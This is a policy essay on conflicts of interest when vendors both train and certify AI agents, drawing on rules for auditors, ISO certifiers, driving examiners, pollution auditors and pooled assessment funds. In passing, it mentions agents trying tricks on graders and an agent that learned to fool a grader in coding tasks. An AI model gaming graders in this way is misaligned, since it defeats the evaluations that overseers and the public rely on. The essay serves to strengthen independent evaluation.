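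Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that didn't, looking at each type of service separately. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or running internal audits, two services that Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, while those that bought various unspecified services had more.

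The result for financial systems challenges the case for the ban, because designing such a system is the standard example of self-review. Palmrose's earlier criticism of the SEC's 2000 rule doesn't make the result wrong. A more serious problem is that a company corrects its accounts only after someone finds an error. If auditors overlook errors in systems their own firms designed, some of those errors will never be corrected, and the systems will look better than they are.

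These correlations can't establish whether consulting affects audits, because companies choose how much consulting to buy. Suppose 60 of 100 fast-growing companies buy a lot of consulting from their auditors, compared with 20 of 100 stable companies. Suppose also that 30% of the fast-growing companies and 10% of the stable ones have suspicious accounts, whether or not they buy a lot of consulting. Consulting has no effect in this example, yet 25% of the heavy buyers have suspicious accounts, compared with 17% of the other companies. A comparison like this could also hide a real bias if well-run companies, which tend to have good accounts, buy more consulting.

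Baghai and Becker avoided much of this difficulty in India by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same company. Researchers usually can't make this comparison with audits, because a company normally has only one auditor. They could make it with AI agents if two assessors rated the same version of an agent and disclosed what else they had sold its developer.

### What an auditor learns from consulting

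Many accountants have argued that consulting makes audits better because it teaches the auditor about the client. Someone who helped install an accounting system knows where employees tend to enter the wrong figures. The finding on tax services fits this argument, although careful companies may also be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors. Similarly, a vendor that trained an agent knows which tasks the agent kept failing and which tricks it tried on the grader. An outside assessor would need time to learn this, and might not learn it at all.

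Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) replied that most of the bias is unconscious. An auditor with a stake in the result reads ambiguous evidence in the client's favor and sincerely believes the conclusion. Knowing more about the client doesn't correct this, because the auditor interprets that knowledge with the same bias. Paul Volcker, the former head of the Federal Reserve, similarly told the SEC that influences from consulting are "insidious, hard-to-pin down" and not always "consciously realized".

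Other witnesses told the SEC that auditors also have reasons to be strict, including their reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. The SEC answered that a firm and its partners have different interests. The partner in charge of a large client and their office earn much of the income from that client, while everyone at the firm shares any damage to its reputation. An AI vendor's account manager could be in a similar position, although most environment startups are so small that a scandal would badly hurt everyone there.

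The knowledge defense is most convincing where the right answer is clear. If an agent refunds $640 instead of $64, the database records the mistake, and a tester who knows the agent's weaknesses will find more such mistakes. The reply matters most when the tester has to use judgment, as with the thief who knew the customer's date of birth. As a compromise, the vendor could give an outside assessor its training tasks and its records of the agent's failures, and let the assessor decide what counts as safe. Some of the vendor's knowledge would be lost in the handover, and a vendor may not want to show its products to a potential competitor. But the public would get most of the benefit of that knowledge without trusting a tester to judge a colleague's work.

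Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how conflicts of interest and unconscious bias affect people who evaluate AI. Until someone does that research, the case for restricting firms that both train and certify AI agents depends on evidence about accountants and other professionals.

### Which environment sales count as self-review

Kalkar and colleagues also apply the Sarbanes-Oxley bans to independent verification organizations (IVOs), the officially designated AI assessors that several US laws and bills provide for. They argue that IVOs should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Their rule on advice would be stricter than the one for auditors, who may recommend improvements to a client's controls.

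Training environments need a separate test because they range from a few tasks written for one agent to a library that every developer can license. One can adapt the SEC's question about audit procedures and ask whether the assessor will have to judge behavior that its own environments helped to teach. As with auditors, the sale should count as self-review unless there is good reason to think the assessor will not have to judge such behavior.

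A vendor that builds safety-training environments for an agent and then rates that agent is clearly judging its own work. For example, the vendor decides what a proper identity check is, teaches it to the agent, and then certifies that the agent's identity checks are proper. This is very close to a firm auditing an accounting system it designed.

An assessor also judges its own work when it retests an agent it helped repair. For example, it might find that an agent mishandles 8% of refunds, sell the developer new training tasks and then test the agent again. Selling repairs also gives the assessor a financial reason to be strict in the first test, since more failures mean more repairs to sell, and a reason to be lenient in the second. An assessor can explain a failure without helping to repair the agent. It could report that the agent skips the identity check when customers are angry, as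 an auditor might report a weak control. If it wrote 300 practice conversations with angry customers, however, it would be helping with the repair, because the agent would learn from them.

Assessment is hard to separate from training when an assessor gives a developer full records of the failed conversations with scores attached, because the developer can easily turn them into training material. If the developer does so, the assessor should retest the agent with new tasks, preferably written by people who had no part in the first test.

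General-purpose environments are harder to classify. A vendor that licenses the same simulated shop to ten developers didn't design any of their agents' controls, and each developer decides how to use the shop. But an agent that practised refunds there learned the vendor's idea of a correct refund, so a vendor that rates the agent's refunds is judging what its own product taught. The vendor may also be more reluctant to admit a flaw in a product that ten customers use than in one it built for a single customer. An off-the-shelf environment should therefore count if the rating covers the kind of behavior it teaches.

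The environment's share of all training is a poor guide to its influence. If the vendor supplied 500 of an agent's 50,000 training tasks, its share is 1%. But if those were the only tasks about verifying customers, everything the agent learned about that in training came from the vendor. An assessor should therefore compare what it sold with each behavior the rating covers.

Coding environments that a firm sells would usually fall outside the test when the firm rates a customer-service agent, but there is some doubt because training changes weights that the agent uses for many kinds of work. An auditor can often trace a figure in a company's accounts back to the system that produced it, but nobody can reliably trace an agent's habit back to one purchased environment. An agent that learned to fool the grader in coding tasks might also try to fool a grader in a simulated shop. A developer could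 check by training a second copy of the agent without the environment and comparing the two, but this would be expensive for a large model.

The vendor's influence can also be indirect. A startup might buy nothing from the vendor but build a customer-service agent on a model that another company trained in one of the vendor's environments. The SEC dealt with a similar case in accounting. An auditor isn't independent if its firm prepares a foreign company's local accounts and the company bases its American accounts on them. By that reasoning, the vendor shouldn't certify the startup's agent. The startup may not know about the conflict, but the vendor knows who bought its environments.

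Sarbanes-Oxley bans services provided at the same time as the audit, while the EU regulation also covers internal controls that the auditor designed in the year before. Neither period would work for AI agents. A vendor could stop selling to a developer in January and certify its agent in March, and the agent would still have what it learned in the vendor's environments. The developer might also reuse the same tasks to train its next model. A cooling-off period should therefore last until the developer releases a model that wasn't trained on the vendor's material and isn't built on one that was.

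These rules for auditors all apply one client at a time. An accounting firm can sell unlimited consulting to companies it doesn't audit, and under a similar rule a vendor could still certify agents from developers that bought nothing relevant from it. This would work for private certificates. But it would be very damaging to public rankings like those of Mercor and Surge AI, because they would have to leave out any customer that had bought training in the field being ranked. Those customers are likely to include the developers of the best models, so the vendors would probably have to hand over the rankings or stop selling the training.

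## Rules for testing laboratories, certifiers and examiners

Laboratories and certifiers have long checked boilers, toys and electrical goods. International standards limit what else they may sell, and accreditors check that they comply. Flying and driving schools are even more like a firm that both trains and certifies AI agents, because they teach candidates who must then be examined, sometimes by their own teacher.

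### Who checks the certifier

For a refrigerator, the chain looks like this:

1. A standard-setter decides how much electricity a refrigerator of a given size may use and how to measure it.
2. A laboratory measures a refrigerator by that method and reports the result.
3. A certifier compares the result with the limit and decides whether to issue a certificate.
4. An accreditor assesses whether the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial, and it can withdraw their accreditation.

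ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, have written standards for these organizations: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17065 for product certifiers and 17011 for accreditors. ENERGY STAR's *Final Draft Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies*, an older document for the US energy-efficiency label, required certifiers to be accredited by a body that followed 17011 and belonged to an international recognition agreement. Certifiers also had to serve any applicant in their field, however small. A similar condition would stop an AI vendor from reserving its certificates for developers that buy its environments.

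Each EU country has only one national accreditor to assess its certifiers, so a certifier that fails can't look for a more lenient accreditor in that country. EU accreditors are also not allowed to compete with the organizations they accredit. An accreditor that sold certificates would gain customers whenever it turned down another certifier, and no higher body would check its own certificates. Kalkar and colleagues want the same separation for AI, so that the body that designates assessors does no evaluations itself.

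### What certifiers may not sell

ISO/IEC 17065 contains the main ban for product certifiers. According to IAS's *Sample 17065 checklist* (2021), an accreditor's form for assessing certifiers, a certifier may not design, manufacture, install, distribute or maintain a product it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. Both bans cover the rest of the certifier's company and any organization it controls, so the fictional vendor couldn't avoid them by moving its testers to another department.

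The standard defines consultancy as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. It dates from 2012, so whether this covers a training environment is debatable. The vendor's 500 tasks on identity checks determined what proof of identity the agent accepts, which suggests that the vendor took part in designing it. The developer chooses the tasks, runs the training and decides when the agent is ready, so the vendor could compare itself to a company that sells machine tools to a carmaker, but a machine tool doesn't determine when a car brakes.

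In *Relationship Between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), the Department of Standards Malaysia, the country's national accreditor, describes consultancy as active and creative participation in developing the system that the certifier will assess. A training course counts as consultancy if it gives a company solutions specific to that company. Certifiers may still teach general courses if the courses include only information that anyone can get for free.

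By this test, tasks the vendor wrote for one developer would count as consultancy. An off-the-shelf shop is harder to classify because it is neither specific to one company nor free.

The ban doesn't cover unrelated work. European Accreditation's *Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) allows a certifier to advise a client in fields where it doesn't certify, as long as it assesses the risk to its impartiality. So the vendor could sell a developer coding environments and still certify the developer's customer-service agent, as it could under the SEC's ban. The clause sets no dollar limit, though an accreditor might decide that no procedure can offset the risk from a $4 million contract.

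ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which a company manages its quality or information security, for example. Department of Standards Malaysia lists its main restrictions:

- These certifiers may not sell management-system consultancy to anyone.
- They may not do a certified client's internal audits. After an internal audit, the recognized remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying the system.
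- The same two-year wait applies if an organization with ties to the certifier advised the client.
- An individual who advised a client should stay off its audits for two years.
- Nobody may suggest that certification would be simpler, faster or cheaper for clients that use a particular consultant.

The rule on marketing would be awkward for some AI vendors. Mercor advertises its training tasks by showing that a model trained on them did much better on Mercor's own benchmark. If that benchmark led to an accredited certificate, Mercor would in effect be telling developers that training with it makes passing easier. Mercor publishes rankings, which need no accreditation, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

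ISO/IEC 42006:2025 builds on 17021-1 and sets requirements for organizations that certify AI management systems. A company with such a certificate might have shown that it reviews every agent before release and investigates complaints, but the certificate doesn't establish that a particular agent refuses to give a customer's address to a thief.

Selling a simulated shop doesn't normally count as advice on a management system, so the vendor could probably certify the developer's management system while training the developer's agents. That would change if the developer's release procedure required every agent to pass the vendor's tasks, because the vendor would then have helped to build the system it was certifying.

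### Laboratories and inspectors

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is more permissive than the standards for certifiers. A laboratory must identify and reduce risks to its impartiality, but it may belong to the company whose products it tests, usually with an organizational firewall between them. One reason to accept this is that a laboratory reports a measurement that others can repeat and leaves the certification decision to a certifier.

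The vendor could use the same division of labor. It would run the tests, report that the agent handled 92% of refunds correctly, and let an outside certifier decide whether that was good enough. But the certifier would rely on a figure that may be ten points too high because the agent had practised in the shop used for the test.

Inspectors examine things like elevators and boilers, and they have to use more judgment than someone reading a meter. ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection organizations into three types:

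- *Type A* has no part in designing, making, selling, using or maintaining what it inspects.
- *Type B* is a separate unit of a larger organization and inspects only for that organization.
- *Type C* may supply the things it inspects and may also work for outside customers, but the same person can't both design and inspect an item.

Some certification programs have similar categories. For example, Building Science Institute's *General Requirements for Verification Organizations* (2024) lets an in-house verifier serve only its parent organization and requires the verifier's staff to have separate responsibilities and reporting lines.

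A developer that tests its own agents would be closest to Type B, and the vendor to Type C. The vendor could therefore inspect the agent if the people who wrote its training tasks took no part in the inspection. If AI ratings had to carry such a letter, readers would at least know from a "C" next to a score from Mercor or Surge AI that the company also sells training.

### Examiners who also teach

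The rules for people who teach and examine are the closest parallel for the fictional vendor's case, because an agent learns from practice, as a student does. These rules mostly restrict the individual teacher and are surprisingly lenient toward organizations.

ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people, allows one company to both train and certify candidates but treats this as a threat to impartiality. Under the conditions set out by the Department of Standards Malaysia, the company must document the threat and show what it does to reduce it. It can't require candidates to take its own course if an equivalent one exists, or give the impression that taking the course makes it easier to pass. An examiner may not examine anyone they have trained in the past two years, unless the certifier shows that a shorter gap won't harm its impartiality.

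The vendor could meet the rule on examiners by choosing testers who had never worked on the developer's training tasks, but it would also have to show that its whole certification process was independent of its training. That would be hard if the agent practised and took its test in the same simulated shop, with the same grader.

European aviation rules allow more overlap between teaching and testing. Under EASA's *FCL.1000 Examiner certificates*, examiners can't test a candidate for a license if they gave that candidate more than 25% of the required flight instruction. An earlier version of the rule excluded examiners who had given the candidate any instruction for the license, according to text quoted in *Examiner Testing Own Student*, a pilots' forum discussion.

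Under British rules, glider examiners may not test students to whom they gave more than 50% of the required flight instruction. UK CAA's *SFCL.405 Limitation of privileges in case of vested interests* adds that examiners must step aside whenever they feel that their objectivity may suffer. This depends on examiners noticing their own bias, which people with conflicts of interest often fail to do. The accompanying UK CAA's *GM1 SFCL.405(a) Limitation of privileges in case of vested Interests* recommends spreading the examiner's lessons over the course rather than giving them near its end, presumably because an instructor who gives the last lessons has already formed a view on whether the student is ready.

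A percentage limit works for pilots because regulators specify how many hours of instruction a license requires. Nobody has specified how much training an agent needs, and a vendor would choose whichever measure kept its share under the limit. Even a vendor with a tiny share of the total may have supplied every task about verifying customers.

### Truck drivers and the case for checking instead of separating

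US regulators have gone back and forth on how strictly to separate training from testing for truck drivers. Most states let private organizations, including driving schools, give the skills test for a commercial license. The Federal Register's *Third Party Commercial Driver's License Testers* (2019) reported that 33 states used both state and private testers and ten used only private ones.

In 2011, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) tried to reduce fraud and unintended bias by barring schools from testing students they had trained, unless the nearest alternative was more than 50 miles away. Petitioners argued that the ban would cause hardship for states, schools and trucking companies, and in 2013 the agency narrowed it to individual examiners. Since then, a school has been able to test its own students as long as the examiner didn't teach them.

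FMCSA proposed dropping even this ban in 2019, at the suggestion of a company called SAGE Truck Driving Schools. It argued that states already had other ways to catch dishonest examiners. At least once every two years, a state has to check each private examiner in one of three ways:

- State employees pose as applicants and take the test.
- A state employee scores applicants alongside the examiner and compares the results.
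- The state retests some of the drivers the examiner has tested.

States also track each examiner's pass rate. FMCSA concluded that removing the ban wouldn't affect safety, but it had little evidence either way. It couldn't confirm SAGE's claim that the ban delayed tests, and it asked states how much fraud they had found. It knew of one recent case in which several applicants passed a test given by their own instructor and then failed a retest. Nobody could say whether the instructor was biased, dishonest or just unqualified. FMCSA said a routine review had uncovered the problem, so the case supports its argument for checking examiners as well as the argument for separating training from testing.

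The ban was still in the rule in January 2025, according to the text published by FindLaw.

FMCSA's argument is worth taking seriously for AI, because an outsider can retest an agent more easily than a person. A tester can run a thousand conversations overnight. But states also require private examiners to use the state's own test and scoring sheets, and AI assessors have no official test. If a second assessor got a different result, the vendor could blame the difference on the tasks.

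Pass rates would also be less useful for detecting bias in AI assessors than in driving examiners. Suppose 70% of candidates normally pass. A driving examiner who passes 85 out of 100 candidates is more than three standard errors above the average, which would give a state good reason to investigate. An AI assessor might assess only eight agents a year. If 70% of agents deserve to pass, an honest assessor would pass all eight about 6% of the time, so even a perfect pass rate would be weak evidence of bias.

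The bond requirement in the truck rules would transfer easily to AI. Private testers generally have to post a bond large enough to pay for retesting drivers if the tester or one of its examiners commits fraud. A similar bond from AI assessors would pay for retesting agents, so developers and their customers wouldn't have to.

States must also give applicants a different version of the written test when they retake it, according to eCFR. In England, the exams regulator Ofqual restricts the seminars that exam boards hold for teachers, because a speaker who knows the upcoming questions might hint at them. Both measures protect the content of the test, much as a holdout set does. A firm that both trains and certifies AI agents would need such protections as well as rules about who may examine whom.

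### California's graded rule for climate verifiers

California takes a less all-or-nothing approach. Fuel suppliers report their fuels' greenhouse gas emissions and can earn valuable credits for cleaner fuels. Many must hire an outside verifier to check their reports. The California Air Resources Board's *Low Carbon Fuel Standard Regulation* (2025) sorts a verifier's conflicts of interest into three levels, based on what the verifier, its related companies and its staff have done for the client in the previous five years.

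| Level | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Shared managers or directors, or any of 21 listed services | The verifier can't do the work |
| Medium | Other services worth 20% or more of the verification fee, or personal or family ties | The verifier needs a plan to deal with the conflict, and the regulator decides |
| Low | No high-level conflict or personal ties, and other services worth less than 20% of the fee | The verifier reports its self-assessment and can start |

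The 21 services include designing the system that manages the reported data, giving engineering advice on building a fuel plant, writing reporting manuals for the client, and trading carbon credits. Some services, such as legal services, always count, while others count only if the verifier would later have to check the results, much like the SEC's bans for auditors.

A plan for handling a medium conflict must show that the verifier has removed anyone with a conflict from the project. If a whole unit has a conflict, the verifier must sell that unit or move it into an independent organization. The verifier must also watch for new conflicts during the work and for a year afterwards, so that it can't give a lenient verdict and take a consulting contract soon after.

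Verifiers of greenhouse-gas reports must list their past services under penalty of perjury on the California Air Resources Board's form, *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* (2019). If a hidden conflict comes to light, the verifier can lose its accreditation and the client may have to pay for a new verification of every affected year, so the client also has a reason to check what the verifier discloses.

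Under the California Code of Regulations, companies that report greenhouse gas emissions can't use the same verifier for more than six consecutive years, even if it does no other work for them. The California Air Resources Board's form describes a three-year break before the verifier can return. The board (2025) explains that a new verifier brings "a new set of eyes" and that a long relationship can make the old one complacent.

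California introduced its fuel rule gradually. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Verification Bodies and Verifiers*, eight types of service that now count as high-level conflicts counted as medium until August 31, 2023, so a verifier could continue if it had a suitable plan. The market for AI assessment is also young, and an immediate ban might disqualify many of the people who know how to test agents. A deadline several years away would give firms time to choose between training and certifying.

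Under California's rule, the vendor's customer-service environments would probably create a high-level conflict, because they resemble technical advice on building the thing it would later verify. If it sold only environments for a separate coding agent, the conflict would still be at least medium, because its $4 million in annual sales to the developer far exceeds 20 percent of its $300,000 rating fee, or $60,000. The vendor would have to convince the regulator that its testers could ignore those sales. California is therefore stricter about unrelated sales than the SEC or ISO/IEC 17065.

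### Which rules would stop the fictional vendor

The table shows how each rule applies to the vendor in two situations. In the first, the vendor sold the environments in which the customer-service agent trained. In the second, it sold the same developer only environments for a separate coding agent. The rules on examining people apply by analogy.

| Rule | Vendor trained the customer-service agent | Vendor trained only the coding agent |
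|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065, product certifiers | No for custom environments, unclear for off-the-shelf ones | Yes, after a risk assessment |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006, management systems | Could probably certify the developer's system, but not the agent | Same |
| ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories | Could test the agent, but not certify it | Same |
| ISO/IEC 17020, inspectors | Could inspect as Type C, with separate staff | Could perhaps inspect as Type A |
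| ISO/IEC 17024, certifying people | Yes, with separate staff and an independent process | Yes |
| European flight examiners | Yes, if the tester supplied 25% of the training or less | Yes |
| US truck-driving examiners | Yes, if the tester didn't train the agent | Yes |
| California verifiers | Probably not | Only if the regulator approves a plan |

The rules for people are more lenient than the rules for products, partly because separating every teacher from every examiner would be expensive. A student pilot in a remote area may have only one school nearby, and about 476,000 Americans a year get the learner's permit they need before a truck-driving test. A single student also has little power over the school, whereas the developer can cancel a $4 million contract.

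Wrongly certifying a person also does less damage than wrongly certifying an agent. An examiner who passes a bad driver puts one bad driver on the road, but if an assessor passes an agent that accepts a date of birth as proof of identity, thousands of shops may install copies that all make the same mistake. Companies sell and copy agents like products, even though agents may learn like students, so the stricter rules for products fit the risk better.

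Those rules still don't cover the off-the-shelf case. Anyone adapting ISO/IEC 17065 for agents would have to state whether supplying training material counts as helping to design the product, and could use the test for self-review to decide.

### What accreditation doesn't establish

Accreditors mainly check whether an organization is competent, impartial and consistent. If the vendor separated its staff, documented its conflicts and trained its testers well, it might satisfy an accreditor even if its test predicted little about how agents behave with real customers. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can properly apply a method that can't support the conclusion.

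A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can usually rely on its method, because chemists have tried it on samples with known amounts of lead. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate methods they develop themselves, but for many questions about AI safety, nobody has yet produced the evidence an accreditor would need to judge such a validation.

Other fields require this kind of evidence. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of American nuclear regulators, whose guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. Drug regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. The written test for American truck drivers has to be "valid and reliable". A reliable test gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. The vendor's test could be reliable, with Agent A scoring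 about 92% every time, but not valid, because some of that score reflects familiarity with the shop.

Researchers could check whether the test predicts real behavior by scoring agents on it and then counting how often each one mishandles a request in real shops. With 20 agents, they might find a correlation of 0.5 between the test's error rate and the real one. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the test could be nearly useless or quite good. With the same correlation and 50 agents, the interval would narrow to about 0.26 to 0.68. Researchers would also need shops willing to share their records and developers who didn't replace their agents during the study.

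Until such studies exist, Kalkar and colleagues want assessors to disclose when they have no validated or sufficiently reliable method for a question, and standard-setters to separate what assessors can already measure well from what they can't. The vendor's certificate might then cover whether the agent keeps refunds below a set limit, which can be checked in a database, but not whether it is "safe". They would also have assessors approved only for particular kinds of work, so one approved to assess classroom tutors couldn't automatically test an agent's hacking skills.

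Assessors need testing too. Forensic laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples for which the organizers already know the correct answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such cases into an assessor's routine work without identifying them, much as American states send employees to pose as truck drivers.

An accreditor could also use hidden cases to measure favoritism. It could give the vendor two copies of an agent with the same known flaw, one under the name of the vendor's $4 million customer and one under the name of a developer that had never bought anything from the vendor. If the vendor failed the non-customer's copy more often over many such pairs, the accreditor would have direct evidence that sales were affecting the vendor's judgments. The customer would have to cooperate, and the vendor's testers would have to believe that the agents were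 real submissions.

This comparison would miss mistakes the vendor makes with every agent, such as accepting a date of birth as proof of identity, because the vendor's testers would pass both copies.

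## Who chooses and pays the assessor

An assessor that sells only ratings still has a reason to please developers, because it wants them to hire it again. Suppose it charges the developer of the customer-service agent $300,000 a year. Under the earlier assumptions for the inflation condition, inflating the rating wouldn't be profitable for one year's fee, but it would be if the assessor expected to collect seven years of fees.

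Even an assessor that charges nothing, such as a nonprofit funded by donations, can depend on a developer, because it needs access to models as much as a business needs fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so assessors may avoid findings that could cost them access to the next model.

Developers can also shop for ratings among honest assessors. Suppose four out of five assessors would fail an agent, while the fifth would pass it because it honestly believes an easier test is enough. The fifth may end up rating most agents if developers choose their assessors, but only about one in five if someone else assigns assessors at random.

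### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the assessor comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires a private auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need a certificate from the regulator and must renew it every two years. They can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they can lose their certificate for filing false reports.

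These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly placed the other 233 under a new one with four parts:

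1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'.

To calculate the accuracy pay, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant $p$:

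$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{college's reading}}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. If it was 100, an auditor who reported 140 where the college measured 200 would score −0.6. The researchers averaged these scores across pollutants. They then paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter, so the average stayed at 45,000.

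Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the usual system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it according to the colleges' readings. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Pool assigns and pays |
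|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The readings just under the limit suggest that auditors picked numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention. An accreditor could look for the same pattern among AI certificates, since an unusually high number of agents that barely pass would be a warning sign.

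In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. If AI assessors respond similarly, changing who hires them could achieve more than looking for more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to shut down or cut off from electricity. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Honest AI ratings might likewise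 do little to improve agents unless developers with bad ratings lose customers or permission to sell.

### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, pooled payment and repeat measurements together because they had too few plants to test each part alone, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They added a bonus for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution in the new system then rose about 0.26 standard deviations above what earlier trends would predict. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomly choose which auditors could earn it, so the evidence is weaker than for the whole package.

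They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even if auditors were paid from the pool or had their measurements repeated. If auditors were paid more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and continue inventing numbers, or pass some of it back to the plant.

By this reasoning, who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays it. A developer could pay a fixed, compulsory fee without gaining influence over its assessor, as long as someone else assigned the assessor. If the government paid the assessor but developers chose it, the assessor would still have a reason to please developers.

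About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report, even though the regulator could close them for this. Some evidence suggests that especially dirty plants were more likely to stay out of the usual system. Random assignment would do even less to prevent such avoidance in AI if developers could decline to be assessed.

### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, drivers choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less.

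Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests done between 2007 and 2010 at 11,423 garages and other facilities. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Besides the test fee, garages could lose service and repair work, which could cost over $2,000 a year for a single car.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other differences the researchers controlled for. Only about 7% of cars failed, so even at the lowest estimate, one more competitor meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

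Areas with many garages may differ from other areas in ways the researchers couldn't measure. To check for this, they looked at 442 facilities that inspected only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. These facilities did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which needed to build a clientele, became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did.

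Regulators were already checking these garages. In 2010, New York's motor vehicles department conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one at every facility, and revoked 66 licenses. The checks may well have prevented worse problems, but competition still pushed up pass rates. A fixed fee and regular checks might therefore not be enough to keep AI assessors from being lenient if developers can still choose their assessor.

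### Assigning credit raters after 2008

The United States considered taking this choice away from banks after the financial crisis. In 2010, the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new structured securities, such as bundles of mortgages. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the idea and to set up an assignment system if it found one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff published their study in December 2012, and the SEC held a public roundtable in May 2013. It never adopted an assignment system, and banks still choose the agencies that rate their securities.

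Reformers of company audits had a similar experience. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. The Gujarat experiment therefore remains unusual, and there is little experience with running such a system for decades.

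### Pooled funds for AI assessment

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to pay for evaluations by IVOs, the officially designated assessors. It would work like this:

1. A law makes AI companies pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work their systems will require.
2. A designation body decides which assessors are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator collects the fees and assigns the work.
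3. Qualified assessors submit plans for an evaluation. A committee compares their expertise and security first, and considers price only among the plans that meet the requirements.
4. The company may object to an assessor that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays for completed stages of work, such as collecting the data and submitting the final assessment. Neither a favorable result nor a larger number of failures earns the assessor more.

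The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it couldn't favor assessors whose conclusions it liked.

Parts of this plan already exist elsewhere. American drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their medicines since 1992, but they can't take a drug to a more lenient reviewer. Public companies pay compulsory fees for the board that oversees their auditors, though this is a weaker precedent because the companies still hire the auditors themselves.

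Kalkar and colleagues would set aside money for repeating evaluations and release it when there are documented signs of risk. In the Gujarat experiment, the colleges instead checked a random fifth of the readings. An assessor that quietly decides doubtful cases in developers' favor may never produce a documented sign of risk, so an AI fund should also repeat some evaluations at random.

An earlier proposal, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), relies on voluntary contributions. Leading developers might each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million per company by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Having a nonprofit in charge would also help with antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their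 money.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and the businesses that use AI. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because both have reasons to want accurate assessments. But they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and did not recommend one.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will try to break the models' safeguards and examine whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026)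 is the sum of the two investments, not Anthropic's fee to Accenture.

Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. Anthropic deserves some credit for saying so, and waiting for such funding could have meant years without embedded evaluators. But the conflict of interest remains, because Anthropic still chose its evaluator and pays it.

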